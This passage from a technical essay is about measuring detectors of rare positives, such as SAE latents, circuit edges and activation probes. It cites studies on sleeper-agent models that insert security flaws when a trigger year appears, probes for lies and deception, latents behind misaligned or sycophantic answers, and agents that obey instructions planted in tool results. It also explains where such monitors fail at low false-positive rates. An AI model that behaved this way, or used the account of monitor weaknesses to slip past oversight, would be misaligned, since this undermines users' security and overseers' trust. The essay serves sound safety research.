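| SAE latent, chosen by its description | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.28 |

The difference-in-means method scores a text by projecting the model's activations onto the difference between their averages on positive and negative training texts. Wu and colleagues note that the order of the methods changes little when positives become rare. But the gaps between their scores change a great deal. Difference in means scores about 0.01 higher than the language-model judge on AUROC but 0.27 higher on F1 at 1% prevalence. Part of the F1 gap may come from ties, since the judge gives only three scores (0, 1 or 2), which leaves few thresholds to choose from.

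The baseline F1 also falls when positives are rare. Calling every text positive gives an F1 of 0.67 on a balanced set and 0.02 at 1% prevalence. The SAE latents' 0.74 on the balanced set is therefore barely above the baseline, while their 0.28 at 1% prevalence is well above it.

Those latents came from a public list of machine-written descriptions. In a separate version, Wu and colleagues chose the latent with the highest AUROC on 144 training texts for each concept. These latents had an average AUROC of 0.917 on the evaluation texts, compared with 0.695 for the latents chosen by description. They were no better for steering, averaging 0.157 out of 2 compared with 0.165. A word-count classifier reached an AUROC of 0.914 on the same evaluation texts, so a latent could do well on them by responding to characteristic words.

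### The best of thousands of latents

The evaluation texts are essential here, because the winner's AUROC on the training texts is too high. Suppose none of the latents in a dictionary of 16,384 has anything to do with the concept. Each has a true AUROC of 0.5, but with m positives and n negatives the estimates have a standard error of

√[(m + n + 1) / (12·m·n)].

The highest of 16,384 independent estimates is typically about four standard errors above 0.5, or slightly less when there are very few positives:

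| Positives | Negatives | Standard error | Average AUROC of the best latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 990 | 0.09 | 0.84 |
| 72 | 72 | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.55 |

With ten texts of each kind, a search through a dictionary of irrelevant latents would usually find one that separates them almost perfectly by chance. Adding 980 negatives only partly fixes this, because there are still only ten positives. Real latents often fire on the same texts and tie at zero on many others, so the inflation would usually be smaller than in the table.

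Irrelevant latents can score perfectly by chance on AUPRC as well as AUROC. With 16,384 irrelevant latents and 1,000 inputs that include one positive, about 16 latents would rank the positive first by chance, and each would have an AUROC and an average precision of 1.

Choosing the latent with the highest AUROC also inflates its score, even when it does detect the concept. Measuring the chosen latent again on fresh inputs, as Wu and colleagues did, removes the inflation. Another check is to shuffle the concept labels many times and record the highest AUROC in the dictionary each time. This shows how high the best AUROC can get by chance, and it preserves the real ties and correlations between latents.

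*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* samples 1,000 texts from each corpus, so chance is a minor concern. It selects 100 latents per configuration, mainly by the difference in average activation between reasoning and ordinary web text divided by the standard deviation. Selecting by AUROC gives similar results. The selected latents do separate the two kinds of text, but not necessarily because they respond to reasoning. Words such as "wait" are far more common in reasoning texts than in web text, so a latent that responds only to such a word can separate the two.

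To test for this, the study inserted a few of each latent's most activating tokens into web text. Between 45% and 90% of the selected latents then fired noticeably more. The 90% figure is generous because the study tried several insertion methods, kept the strongest effect for each latent and counted small effects. In the main configurations, 23 to 66 of the 100 latents showed large effects.

A language model then searched for counterexamples to 248 of the remaining latents. It wrote non-reasoning texts meant to activate them, and paraphrases of reasoning texts meant to preserve the meaning without activating them. None of the 248 met the study's criteria for a reasoning latent. The test was demanding because the model had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, and a latent that failed could still be a useful detector on ordinary text. But random samples from the two corpora would rarely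 include such hard negatives and hard positives, so neither AUROC nor AUPRC on those samples would have revealed these failures.

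## Searching a dictionary or a circuit for rare components

Testing the top-ranked latents or circuit edges shows how many of them are positive. Counting the positives that rank lower requires either more tests or a model whose positives are already known.

### Latents that cause misaligned behaviour

Dupre la Tour and Mossing searched for latents that cause unwanted behaviour in two models. One model gave broadly misaligned answers after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information, and the other sometimes validated a user's beliefs when it should not have. Their SAEs typically have about two million latents, too many to test by steering, so they made shortlists of 100 in two ways.

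The older method ranks latents by activation difference, meaning how much more active each latent is in the misaligned model than in a separate, well-behaved one. A latent can differ greatly between the models without causing the behaviour. The newer method, attribution, estimates each latent's effect and needs only the misaligned model. Dupre la Tour and Mossing sampled pairs of completions from the same prompts, one with the behaviour and one without (35 pairs for the first model and 148 for the second). For a latent with decoder direction d, the attribution at one token of the prompt is

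attribution = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d),

where a is the activation vector, ā is its average over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the completion's log-loss with respect to a. This approximates how much less likely the completion would become if the model's activation along d were set to its average. They averaged attribution over tokens and pairs, and ranked latents by the difference between completions with and without the behaviour.

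They then labelled each shortlisted latent by steering. They suppressed it in the misaligned model or amplified it in the well-behaved one, sampled new completions and had GPT-5 grade them. In both cases, "many" of the latents chosen by attribution changed the behaviour. They plotted the individual effects but gave no count. The attribution shortlist contained more such latents than the activation-difference shortlist, and its latents had a larger average effect. The same latent, associated with provocative text, had the highest attribution for both behaviours.

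This effectively compares precision at k, with k = 100. Both shortlists come from the same search problem, so prevalence can't explain the difference between them. All 100 latents were tested, so there is no sampling error from choosing which ones to label. The remaining uncertainty comes from the prompts, the grader and the cut-off for a causal effect. The plots show the typical range of effects from steering with random latents, which is a sensible reference. If that range covered the middle 95% of random latents, two or three of every 100 would exceed it in the desired direction.

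Recall is unknown because the latents outside the shortlist are untested. If 0.5% of two million latents were causal, there would be 10,000 of them, and a shortlist of 100 would contain only 1% of them even if every latent on it were causal. Testing a random sample of the remaining latents would help very little. If a researcher tested 300 and found none causal, the 95% upper confidence bound would still be about 1%, or 20,000 latents.

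Comparing two shortlists gives an upper limit on the recall of each. If one has 40 causal latents, the other has 25, and 10 are on both, then at least 55 causal latents exist. Recall is therefore at most 73% for the first shortlist and 45% for the second.

Attribution is also likely to miss positives whose activation is close to average on the chosen prompts. The formula gives such a latent a score near zero, even if amplifying it would change the behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing note that attribution is best for finding what caused a completion, while the gradient alone is better for finding what could steer the model towards one.

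### The cost of verified recall

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, measure how much testing it takes to find the components that matter. They test a component by activation patching, which replaces its activation with its value on another prompt and measures the change in the output. Testing every component this way can be impractical, because a 70-billion-parameter model like Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations to patch on a 1,024-token prompt. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass, using the same kind of gradient approximation as latent attribution.

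Researchers can then patch components individually, starting with the highest estimate. This step, verification, exposes false positives at the cost of one test each. A false negative stays hidden until the researcher reaches its place in the list. Kramár and colleagues therefore count the forward passes needed to verify the K components with the largest true effects:

cost = cost of the estimates + r,

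where r is the place of the lowest-ranked of those K components. Precision at place r is K/r, so r/K, the number of tests per component found, is one divided by precision. A perfect ranking needs K tests.

The example dictionary shows how strongly this cost depends on the required recall. The table gives the approximate number of latents a researcher would have to test with the two rankings from earlier sections:

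| Positives to find | Tests, AUROC 0.95 | Tests, AUROC 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 41 of 82 | 204 | 41 |
| 74 of 82 | 2,500 | 13,000 |
| 82 of 82 | 8,700 | 16,000 |

With the ranking that is better for high recall, finding the last eight positives takes more than twice as many tests as finding the first 74. Kramár and colleagues report the compute needed for both full recall and 90% recall. On Pythia-12B, relaxing the target to 90% showed that only a small minority of the important components had badly wrong estimates.

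They trace the false negatives to two causes. In an attention head whose weights are saturated, a small change has almost no effect, so the gradient doesn't reflect the effect of a large one. In other cases, a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, and a small error in one of them makes the estimated total far too low. Their corrected method recomputes the attention weights and repeats the backward pass, each time removing one layer's contribution to the gradient. The repeated passes require extra compute upfront, which is worthwhile only if they uncover components the simpler method would have missed.

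Kramár and colleagues also propose a way to check for large effects that the shortlist missed. They set aside the components with the highest estimates (1,024 in their example) and patch random subsets of the rest. For each component, they compare the average effect of subsets that include it with the average effect of those that don't, and calculate an upper confidence limit for its effect. Each patch tests many components at once, so the method can rule out a large missed effect without patching every component separately. It doesn't count small missed effects, and it assumes that the effects of components roughly add up. Someone adapting it to steering would first have to check that assumption, since strong steering with many latents at once could easily disrupt the model in ways that no single latent does.

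### Circuit edges as positives and negatives

Research on circuits instead evaluated rankings against circuits that people had already found. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* introduced ACDC, an algorithm that works backwards from a model's output. It replaces the information passing along each edge with information from a corrupted prompt. If this changes the model's output distribution by less than a threshold, it permanently removes the edge.

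The study tested whether such methods find the edges that perform a task, measured by recall, and leave out the rest, measured by the FPR. It treated edges in the published circuit as positives and all others as negatives. Each threshold gives one set of edges and hence one point on the ROC curve.

Three of the tasks use language models. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model reads a sentence in which two named people go to a store and one gives something away, and it has to name the other as the recipient. In Greater-Than, it completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. In the docstring task, it predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation. The circuits make up 0.8% to 3.2% of the edges.

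The ACDC study warns that these reference circuits probably include unnecessary edges and omit important ones. Labeling conventions also affect the number of positives, and therefore the prevalence. For IOI, earlier researchers had described groups of attention heads, so the study connected every head in one group to every head in the next, which contributed to the circuit's total of 1,041 edges. For Greater-Than, it left out many early connections that would have made up more than half of the circuit.

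### The precision implied by an edge AUROC

Published edge counts make it possible to convert these AUROCs to precision, given an assumption about the shape of the scores. The calculation below assumes normal scores of equal width, as in earlier sections. For Greater-Than, ACDC's AUROC of 0.853 means that the two distributions are 1.48 standard deviations apart. At a recall of 0.5, the FPR is then 0.069. Half of the 262 circuit edges is 131, and 6.9% of the 32,661 other edges is about 2,250, so

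precision = 131 / (131 + 2,250) = 0.055.

The same calculation for all three tasks gives:

| Task | Circuit edges | All edges | Prevalence | AUROC | Implied precision at recall 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 37 | 1,377 | 2.7% | 0.982 | 90% |
| IOI | 1,041 | 32,923 | 3.2% | 0.869 | 22% |
| Greater-Than | 262 | 32,923 | 0.8% | 0.853 | 6% |

The AUROCs for IOI and Greater-Than differ by only 0.016, but the implied precisions differ by a factor of four, mostly because the Greater-Than circuit is a quarter the size of the IOI circuit.

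These figures are rough and can be very wrong. In the same study, a run of ACDC on Greater-Than selected 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand, so its precision was 100% at a recall of 26%. At that recall, the normal model with an AUROC of 0.853 would give a precision of 11%.

The 68-edge run removed edges based on their effect on the task's performance measure, not on the whole output distribution. With that setting, ACDC's AUROC on Greater-Than was 0.461, worse than chance. The low area must come from the part of the curve beyond those 68 edges. The study also drew pessimistic steps between measured points, which lowers the area wherever the points are far apart. A researcher who wanted a short list of reliable edges but chose settings by AUROC would have rejected this one.

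### MIB and circuits known in advance

In MIB, Mueller and colleagues avoided uncertain reference circuits by building the circuit into a transformer trained on IOI, with six layers and four attention heads per layer. The best method, which uses gradients to estimate each edge's effect, had an AUROC of 0.81.

Mueller and colleagues don't give the number of edges in the model or its circuit, so converting this AUROC to precision also requires assuming a prevalence. If the circuit contained 5.7% of the edges, the median in Tan and colleagues' test cases, precision would be about 22% at a recall of 0.5.

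Results from a single circuit are noisy. Random scores had an AUROC of 0.44 instead of the expected 0.5, and a gap that large would not be unusual for one random ranking when the circuit has about 20 edges. Differences of a few hundredths between methods are therefore weak evidence that one is better.

Patching each edge individually had an AUROC of only 0.28, although it directly measures the effects that gradient-based methods estimate. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples, and that the effect of removing one edge may not predict the effect of removing several together. Verifying edges by patching finds those with large individual effects, which may not be the edges of the circuit.

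The benchmark's other models have no known circuit, so MIB evaluates how well the selected edges reproduce the model's behaviour. Let m be the difference between the model's scores (logits) for two competing answers. The faithfulness of a circuit is

f = [m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)] / [m(full model) − m(empty circuit)].

Mueller and colleagues measure f at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges. The area under the curve is the circuit performance ratio (CPR), which is higher when the circuit includes edges that help with the task. The area between the curve and f = 1 is the circuit-model distance (CMD), which is lowest when the circuit behaves like the full model. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition that used both measures, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports CMD for a newer attribution method.

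CPR and CMD need no labels, but like AUROC, they give little weight to the smallest selections, because circuits with more than 10% of the edges account for 90% of the horizontal axis. Suppose one method restores the full behaviour with 1% of the edges, another needs 5%, and any smaller circuit from either method restores nothing. On MIB's ten sizes, their CMDs would differ by only about 0.03. For IOI on Llama 3.1, three of the gradient-based methods tie with a CMD of 0.01.

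### Ten circuit sizes or every threshold

Tan and colleagues show how much AUROC can depend on the choice of thresholds. Their 16 test cases are also small transformers with known circuits. Following MIB, they first drew each ROC curve from circuits of ten sizes and joined the points with straight lines. They then repeated the evaluation using every distinct score as a threshold.

Measuring AUROC at only MIB's ten sizes can hide differences between methods. Suppose a graph has 100 edges, five of them in the circuit, and two methods both rank four circuit edges in the top four places. One ranks the fifth circuit edge 21st and the other ranks it 50th. MIB's sizes include 20% and 50% of the edges but nothing in between, so both methods have an AUROC of 0.934. With every threshold included, the AUROCs are 0.966 and 0.905, respectively. In the smallest of Tan and colleagues' graphs, which have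 110 edges, the three smallest sizes include no edges.

With ten sizes, the highest median AUROC belonged to EAP-IG, which averages gradients at several points between the original and corrupted inputs. PGExplainer, which learns a mask that preserves the model's output, came second with 0.950, and the graph neural network came third with 0.946. With every threshold, ACDC moved into first place and PGExplainer fell below the graph neural network. The table compares five methods, including EAP, a simpler gradient-based estimate:

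| Method | Median AUROC, every threshold | Median precision at circuit size | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Graph neural network | 0.945 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| PGExplainer | 0.887 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

For precision at circuit size, a method may select at most as many edges as the known circuit contains. (The graph neural network's AUROC in this table comes from a different configuration, because cross-validation chose another one when the AUROC used every threshold.)

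Tan and colleagues keep the ten sizes as their main evaluation because all methods are evaluated the same way on them. ACDC doesn't produce a score for each edge, so even in the second evaluation its curve has at most 16 measured points. For someone who wants a short list of edges, the precision column is more useful than either AUROC. ACDC is well ahead of the graph neural network on precision, although it was slightly behind on the ten-size AUROC.

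Precision also changed more than AUROC in one of the paper's own experiments. The graph neural network lets connected edges exchange information. Turning off this exchange lowered the median AUROC from 0.946 to 0.926, but lowered precision at circuit size from 0.53 to 0.38 and recall from 0.46 to 0.30.

Under the normal model, an AUROC of 0.946 and a prevalence of 5.7% would imply a precision of about 75% at a recall of 0.46, but the measured median was 53%. Medians over 16 varied cases don't combine exactly, but the model overestimated precision here and greatly underestimated it for the 68-edge run of ACDC. Where labels exist, it is better to measure precision directly.

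### Label errors when positives are rare

If a steering test mislabels a random 1% of the example dictionary's latents, it labels 163 negatives as positive and about one of the 82 positives as negative. Two-thirds of the 244 positive labels are then wrong.

The table shows the effect on the ranking with a true AUROC of 0.95:

| Measure | Correct labels | 1% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.65 |
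| AUPRC | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Recall in the top 204 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Precision in the top 100 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

AUROC and recall fall sharply because most of the latents labelled positive are actually negatives scattered through the list. Precision in the top 100 barely changes, since only 69 of those latents are negative and, on average, fewer than one of the 69 is mislabelled. This is a practical advantage of testing a shortlist, as Dupre la Tour and Mossing did. At the same error rate, testing all two million latents would produce about 20,000 false positives.

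Precision among the top-ranked latents is less reliable when the grader's errors are related to the score. Suppose a grader mistakes dramatic text for misaligned text, and high-scoring latents often produce dramatic text. If the grader wrongly accepted 20 of the 69 negatives in the top 100, measured precision would rise from 0.31 to 0.51.

Errors in the other direction make a good method look worse. A real circuit edge that is missing from the reference counts as a false positive, and a good method will rank such edges near the top. In the docstring task, ACDC selected an attention head that the original researchers left out of their first list of eight but later added to improve their circuit's performance. That list also contained two heads that turned out to be irrelevant to the task. With a low threshold on IOI, ACDC selected several heads that the published circuit lacks, and the labels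 don't show whether these are mistakes by ACDC or omissions from the reference.

Models with built-in circuits have more reliable labels, although these still need checking. Tan and colleagues tried to create 30 additional models from known programs and rejected 21 because the trained models did not reproduce the programs' behaviour. Models with built-in circuits are also small and artificial, so a method that works well on them may work less well on an ordinary language model.

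Retesting reduces random errors in steering labels. In the dictionary, a second independent test of the 244 apparent positives would leave fewer than two false ones among about 80 real ones, and would add only 1.5% to the number of tests needed to cover every latent. If the grader makes the same mistake twice, researchers need a different kind of test, such as a second grader or human readers.

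## Which measure to report for which question

The right measure depends on how the ranking will be used. Flores and colleagues distinguish uses by whether a fixed number of items will be selected, as when choosing latents for steering tests, or each item gets its own decision, as when a monitor checks every incoming prompt. They also distinguish uses by whether the evaluator already knows the cut-off. For selecting a fixed number of items, they recommend precision and recall at k if that number is known and AUROC or AUPRC if it is not. For separate decisions, they recommend net benefit if the relative harms of false positives and false negatives are known, and otherwise the Brier score or log loss. The Brier score and log loss need scores that work as probabilities, so they are unsuitable for scores such as neighbour density.

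For rare items, a similar sorting gives these choices:

| Use of the ranking | Measure |
|---|---|
| Testing a fixed number of top items | Precision and recall at that number |
| Finding nearly all the positives | Number of items to check for a set recall |
| Monitoring every input | Recall at a fixed low FPR, and precision at the expected prevalence |
| Comparing rankings of one dictionary when the budget is unknown | AUPRC, with the prevalence |
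| Checking for any signal, or comparing populations with different prevalences | AUROC |

### A fixed number of tests

Alongside precision at k, a researcher can report recall at k, the share of all positives that are in the top k. For the dictionary with 82 positives, the two rankings from earlier sections give these averages:

| Latents tested (k) | Precision, AUROC 0.95 | Precision, AUROC 0.75 | Recall, AUROC 0.95 | Recall, AUROC 0.75 |
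|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.063 | 0.043 | 0.77 | 0.53 |

The 0.75 ranking is better for 10 or 100 tests, and the 0.95 ranking is better for 1,000. If it's unclear how many tests readers can run, a paper can report results for several values of k.

At any one k, recall is precision times k/82, so the two measures agree on which ranking is better, but their maximum values differ. Precision at 1,000 cannot exceed 0.082 in this dictionary, so 0.063 is a good result. The maximum recall at 10 is 0.12, which the 0.75 ranking reaches. Precision at k is easier to measure because it requires labels only for the shortlist, while recall requires the number of positives in the whole dictionary.

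Testing only part of a long shortlist saves work but may not show which ranking has higher precision. If a researcher tested a random 100 of the top 1,000 latents, the estimated precision would have a standard error of about 0.02, as large as the difference between the two rankings.

### A search that must miss little

Someone who wants to find every latent behind a dangerous behaviour needs to know how many tests that will take. In the dictionary, reaching 90% recall takes 2,500 tests (2 million completions) with the 0.95 ranking and 13,000 tests (10.4 million completions) with the 0.75 ranking.

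A researcher can estimate the number of tests needed from known positives alone, by scoring the whole dictionary and noting where those positives rank. A randomly chosen positive has a 10% chance of being in the lowest-ranked tenth of all positives. With 29 known positives, the chance that none is in that tenth is 0.9²⁹, or just under 5%. Testing every latent down to the lowest-ranked of the 29 would therefore reach at least 90% recall with 95% confidence. The guarantee fails if the known positives are easier to find than the others, which is likely when researchers found them with a similar score.

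Medical researchers have compared rankings only at high recall. *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data* describes a study comparing a computer program with radiologists at separating malignant from benign growths on mammograms. The researchers considered a missed cancer worse than an unnecessary biopsy, so they compared the ROC curves only where recall was at least 0.9. The program was significantly better in that range (p = 0.03), but the difference in full AUROC was not significant (p = 0.21).

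### A detector that is always on

An activation probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that reads a model's activations. Researchers hope to use probes to monitor models for deception and other misbehaviour. A monitor receives inputs one at a time, so the operator must fix the threshold beforehand and can't work down a ranked list. The operator also has to deal with every false alarm, and the number of false alarms is the FPR times the number of harmless inputs.

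Suppose a monitor reads 10 million inputs, of which 1,000 are positive, and that two probes have the same ROC curves as the two rankings:

| FPR | False alarms | Positives caught, AUROC 0.95 | Positives caught, AUROC 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 222 | 501 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 500 | 505 |
| 5% | 500,000 | 752 | 525 |

At an FPR of 0.1%, the probe with the lower AUROC detects more than twice as many positives as the other, but fewer than 5% of the examples it flags are positive.

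These three rates come from *PSA*, a post on the forum LessWrong, which proposes that alignment researchers report recall at FPRs of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.05 and plot ROC curves with logarithmic axes. The proposal borrows from research on privacy attacks. An attack that reveals a secret about one person in 1,000 with certainty, and guesses for everyone else, is a serious threat, but its AUROC is only about 0.5005. An attack that does slightly better than chance on everyone can have the same AUROC. At an FPR of 0.00001, the first attack has roughly 100 times the recall of the second.

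Logarithmic axes make such differences visible. On a linear axis, FPRs below 0.001 take up a thousandth of the width. On a logarithmic axis from 0.0001 to 1, those between 0.0001 and 0.001 take up a quarter. The number of negatives still limits what the plot can show. With 500 negatives, the lowest FPR above zero is 0.002, and a logarithmic axis can't show zero.

The post responds to Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*, which tested probes on models trained to misbehave. In the main example, the model answers coding questions normally when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts security flaws when it gives the year as 2024. To build one probe, the researchers asked whether the model was a helpful AI and subtracted its activations for the answer "yes" from those for "no". This probe had an AUROC of 99.3%, and several others exceeded 99%.

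Because the AUROCs were so close together, Anthropic's plots also zoomed in on FPRs from 0 to 5%. *PSA* endorses this but notes that readers could estimate recall from these plots at an FPR of 1% and not at 0.1%, so someone with a new probe could make only limited comparisons. Anthropic's researchers agreed that the field would benefit from better standard measures for rare, consequential events. They redrew their main plot with logarithmic axes and added a table of recall at the three suggested FPRs.

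Recall and FPR are also the right measures to report when a decision depends on the harm that errors cause. Net benefit combines them with the prevalence and the relative harm of a false alarm, so a paper that reports both lets each operator use their own figures for the other two. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, show how much precision depends on prevalence. Their hypothetical defence against impersonation on calls stops 90% of attacks and interrupts 1% of legitimate calls. Its precision is 47.6% if 1% of calls are attacks, 8.3% if 0.1% are, and 0.9% if 0.01% are.

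Since operators rarely know the true attack rate, Ho and colleagues advise reporting precision over a plausible range of rates. They also suggest checking only high-value decisions, such as large transfers, where attacks make up a larger share of the calls.

### Thresholds in practice

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tests whether probes with high AUROCs work at thresholds fixed in advance. In one experiment, an AI agent read a tool result containing planted instructions, and probes predicted whether the agent would carry them out. The agent made ten attempts at each case. One probe had an AUROC of 0.922 over single attempts. At a threshold meant to raise false alarms in at most 5% of cases, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instructions.

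The contrast is smaller than it looks, because the AUROC is computed over attempts and the detection rate over cases. For the experiment's main probe, AUROC over cases was only 0.803. The threshold was also stricter than intended, since it produced no false alarms on the test set. The looser thresholds, meant to allow false alarms in 10% of cases, instead produced them in 18.7% to 20.0%, probably because the test cases differed from those used to set the thresholds.

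Gao's distinction between attempts and cases matters for any monitor that checks an agent repeatedly. If each check of a harmless task has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, ten checks have about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. The FPR per check can therefore look acceptable even when the FPR per task is too high.

Setting the threshold also requires at least 59 independent negatives to be 95% confident that the FPR is at most 5%, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Another experiment, on agents using a web application, had an AUROC of 0.874 but only 23 negatives for setting the threshold. Gao reports no recall for that experiment because no finite threshold would have met the requirement.

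Other probe studies have found that recall at a fixed FPR can tell a different story from AUROC:

- *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) predicts which families of physics questions are sensitive to shortcuts in a language model's reasoning. The predictor that combined activations with other information had the highest AUROC and AUPRC. At an FPR of 10%, it missed 71.4% of the sensitive families, while a simpler one based on the model's uncertainty missed 64.3%. With 135 families in total, this gap is fewer than ten families.
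- *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) moved probes from one model to another. Recall at an FPR of 10% put the methods in the same order as AUROC, but with larger gaps. On one dataset of harmful text, recall was 82% for a probe trained on the same model and 55% for a transferred probe without calibration.

A method can raise AUROC while lowering recall at a fixed false positive rate (FPR). *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) reports AUROC and recall at 1% FPR for probes trained on very few positives to detect spam emails and dishonest answers. With one to ten spam emails, training on 1,750 negatives instead of a balanced set raised AUROC by 0.045 and recall by 0.093, averaged over the five best probes. In tests of the same probes on text messages, the extra negatives raised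 AUROC by 0.012 but lowered recall by 0.031.

Half of the items in the test sets were positive. This doesn't bias either measure, since neither depends on prevalence, but more negatives would have given a more precise estimate of recall at an FPR of 1%. The test sets also required many more positives than were used to train the probes. A developer who had found only three cases of misbehaviour could train such a probe but could not measure its recall with any precision.

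### Partial AUROC

Recall at a single FPR depends on the exact rate chosen. Partial AUROC averages recall over a range of FPRs instead. Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Partial AUC Maximization from Positive-unlabeled Data*, define it for FPRs between α and β as

partial AUROC = [1/(β − α)] × ∫ recall(u) du, from u = α to u = β,

where recall(u) is the recall at an FPR of u. If α is zero, this is the chance that a random positive outscores a negative drawn at random from the top-scoring share β of the negatives. With β = 0.01, for example, each positive competes only with the top 1% of negatives.

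On this scale a random ranking scores β/2, so the chance level changes with the limit. Many papers therefore use McClish's standardised version,

½ × [1 + (A − β²/2) / (β − β²/2)],

where A is the area under the ROC curve from 0 to β, before dividing by β. A random ranking then scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. *Stemma* (2026), which tests whether one language model derives from another, reports this version up to an FPR of 0.05, together with recall at 1%. scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.roc_auc_score* also returns it when the user sets a maximum FPR.

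For the two rankings, the two versions give:

| FPR limit | Average recall, AUROC 0.95 | Average recall, AUROC 0.75 | Standardised, AUROC 0.95 | Standardised, AUROC 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| 0.004 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

The same ranking at the same FPR limit can score 0.38 or 0.69 depending on the version of the measure, so a paper has to state which version it uses. The choice of limit matters even more, because the order of the rankings reverses at an FPR of about 0.03.

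*omicsNPC*, a method for combining several kinds of genetic data, uses a limit of 0.1 because laboratories can follow up only a few genes. A limit matched to the number of follow-up tests would be much lower, as in the searches for antibodies and latents discussed earlier.

Partial AUROC is most useful when the tolerable FPR has a known range but no exact value. It also suits comparisons between populations with different prevalences when only the top of each ranking matters. If both FPR and recall have limits, two-way partial AUROC covers only the part of the curve that meets both, as *Closing the Approximation Gap of Partial AUC Optimization* (2025) explains.

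Comparisons of partial AUROC may lack statistical power and can depend strongly on the chosen range, according to *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve*. Flores and colleagues add that attempts to use part of the ROC curve have not produced a clear interpretation in terms of decisions. When k or the FPR is known, the simpler measures are easier to act on.

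Gao also trained a monitor to predict whether a model would refuse a request, using partial AUROC up to an FPR of 10% as the training objective. Compared with ordinary training, this lowered AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918. Recall at the threshold set for a 10% FPR rose from 0.778 to 0.811, and the actual FPR fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. The result is exploratory because Gao had already seen the test results. A version trained for an FPR of 5% lowered recall from 0.719 to 0.574.

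Kumagai and colleagues show that one can estimate partial AUROC without labelled negatives. If S is the share of all items above a threshold and p is the prevalence, then

FPR = (S − p·recall) / (1 − p).

This estimate is less sensitive to errors in the prevalence than the similar estimate of precision. In the earlier example, where the prevalence was known only to lie between 0.24% and 0.92%, precision could be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.37, but the estimated FPR would range only from 0.008 to 0.011.

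### One dictionary, unknown budget

AUPRC is a reasonable summary when researchers compare several scores on one dictionary, care most about the top-ranked latents and don't know how many they will test. Prevalence is the same for every score on that dictionary, so differences in AUPRC reflect the rankings. Readers still need the prevalence to see how far each AUPRC is above chance.

AUPRC has a built-in weighting of the different parts of the list. In the running example, it is higher for the 0.75 ranking, which is better for up to about 200 tests but worse for 1,000. Reporting precision at a few values of k alongside AUPRC would show where the better ranking changes.

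### Whether a score carries any signal

Some studies test only whether a model's activations contain information about a property. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) compares probes trained on ordinary activations with probes trained on SAE latents, using one dataset of lies for training and four others for testing. They chose AUROC as their main measure because they wanted to know how well each representation separates truthful from deceptive answers. They accept that a deployed lie detector would have to meet a strict limit on false positives, and leave that test to future work.

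Their results support this choice. On one test set, models falsely denied knowing how to do something hazardous, and a logistic probe had an AUROC of about 0.14. The probe usually scored lies below truthful answers, so the activations contained a signal, but the scores were reversed. Recall at a low FPR would have been near zero, about the same as for a probe with no signal.

Recall at the probes' default threshold would also have been misleading. One probe had a recall of 0 on a test set where its AUROC was 0.62, because the threshold did not suit the new data. On another test set, the same type of probe had a recall of 0.90 and an AUROC of 0.44, so it must have flagged a large share of the truthful answers too.

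AUROC also suits comparisons between populations with different prevalences, provided the mix of negatives is similar. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which tests whether language models can tell evaluations from real use, uses AUROC as its main measure partly for this reason. It scores each transcript by the share of yes-or-no questions on which the model judges the transcript to be an evaluation. With 20 questions, the score has at most 21 distinct values, so there may be no threshold that gives an FPR close to 1%.

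A score can be useful even if its AUROC is near 0.5. Suppose a score ranks four of the dictionary's 82 positives first and orders everything else at random. Its AUROC is 0.52, which is within one standard error of chance even with every latent labelled, but its AUPRC is about ten times the chance level. Ruling out a useful signal therefore also requires checking the top of the ranking.

### What to report with the measure

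Whatever the measure, readers need six further facts to interpret it:

- The numbers of positives and negatives. The positives usually limit how precise AUROC, AUPRC and recall can be, while the negatives determine the lowest FPR that anyone can measure.
- How the researchers sampled the items. An FPR applies only to negatives like the ones tested. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes*, for example, sets its threshold for an FPR of 1% on chat data unrelated to deception. The rate could be higher for honest answers in situations that invite deception.
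- Prevalence in the sample and in the full dictionary, or in normal use for a detector. The first is necessary for interpreting AUPRC, and the second for calculating the precision to expect in practice. If the second is unknown, a range is better than a single guess.
- An interval for each measure, and the unit used to calculate it. Related items do not provide independent evidence. *Scalable next-scale autoregression for medical image generation across anatomical regions* (2026) resamples whole cases when it computes its intervals, because several image slices can come from the same case.
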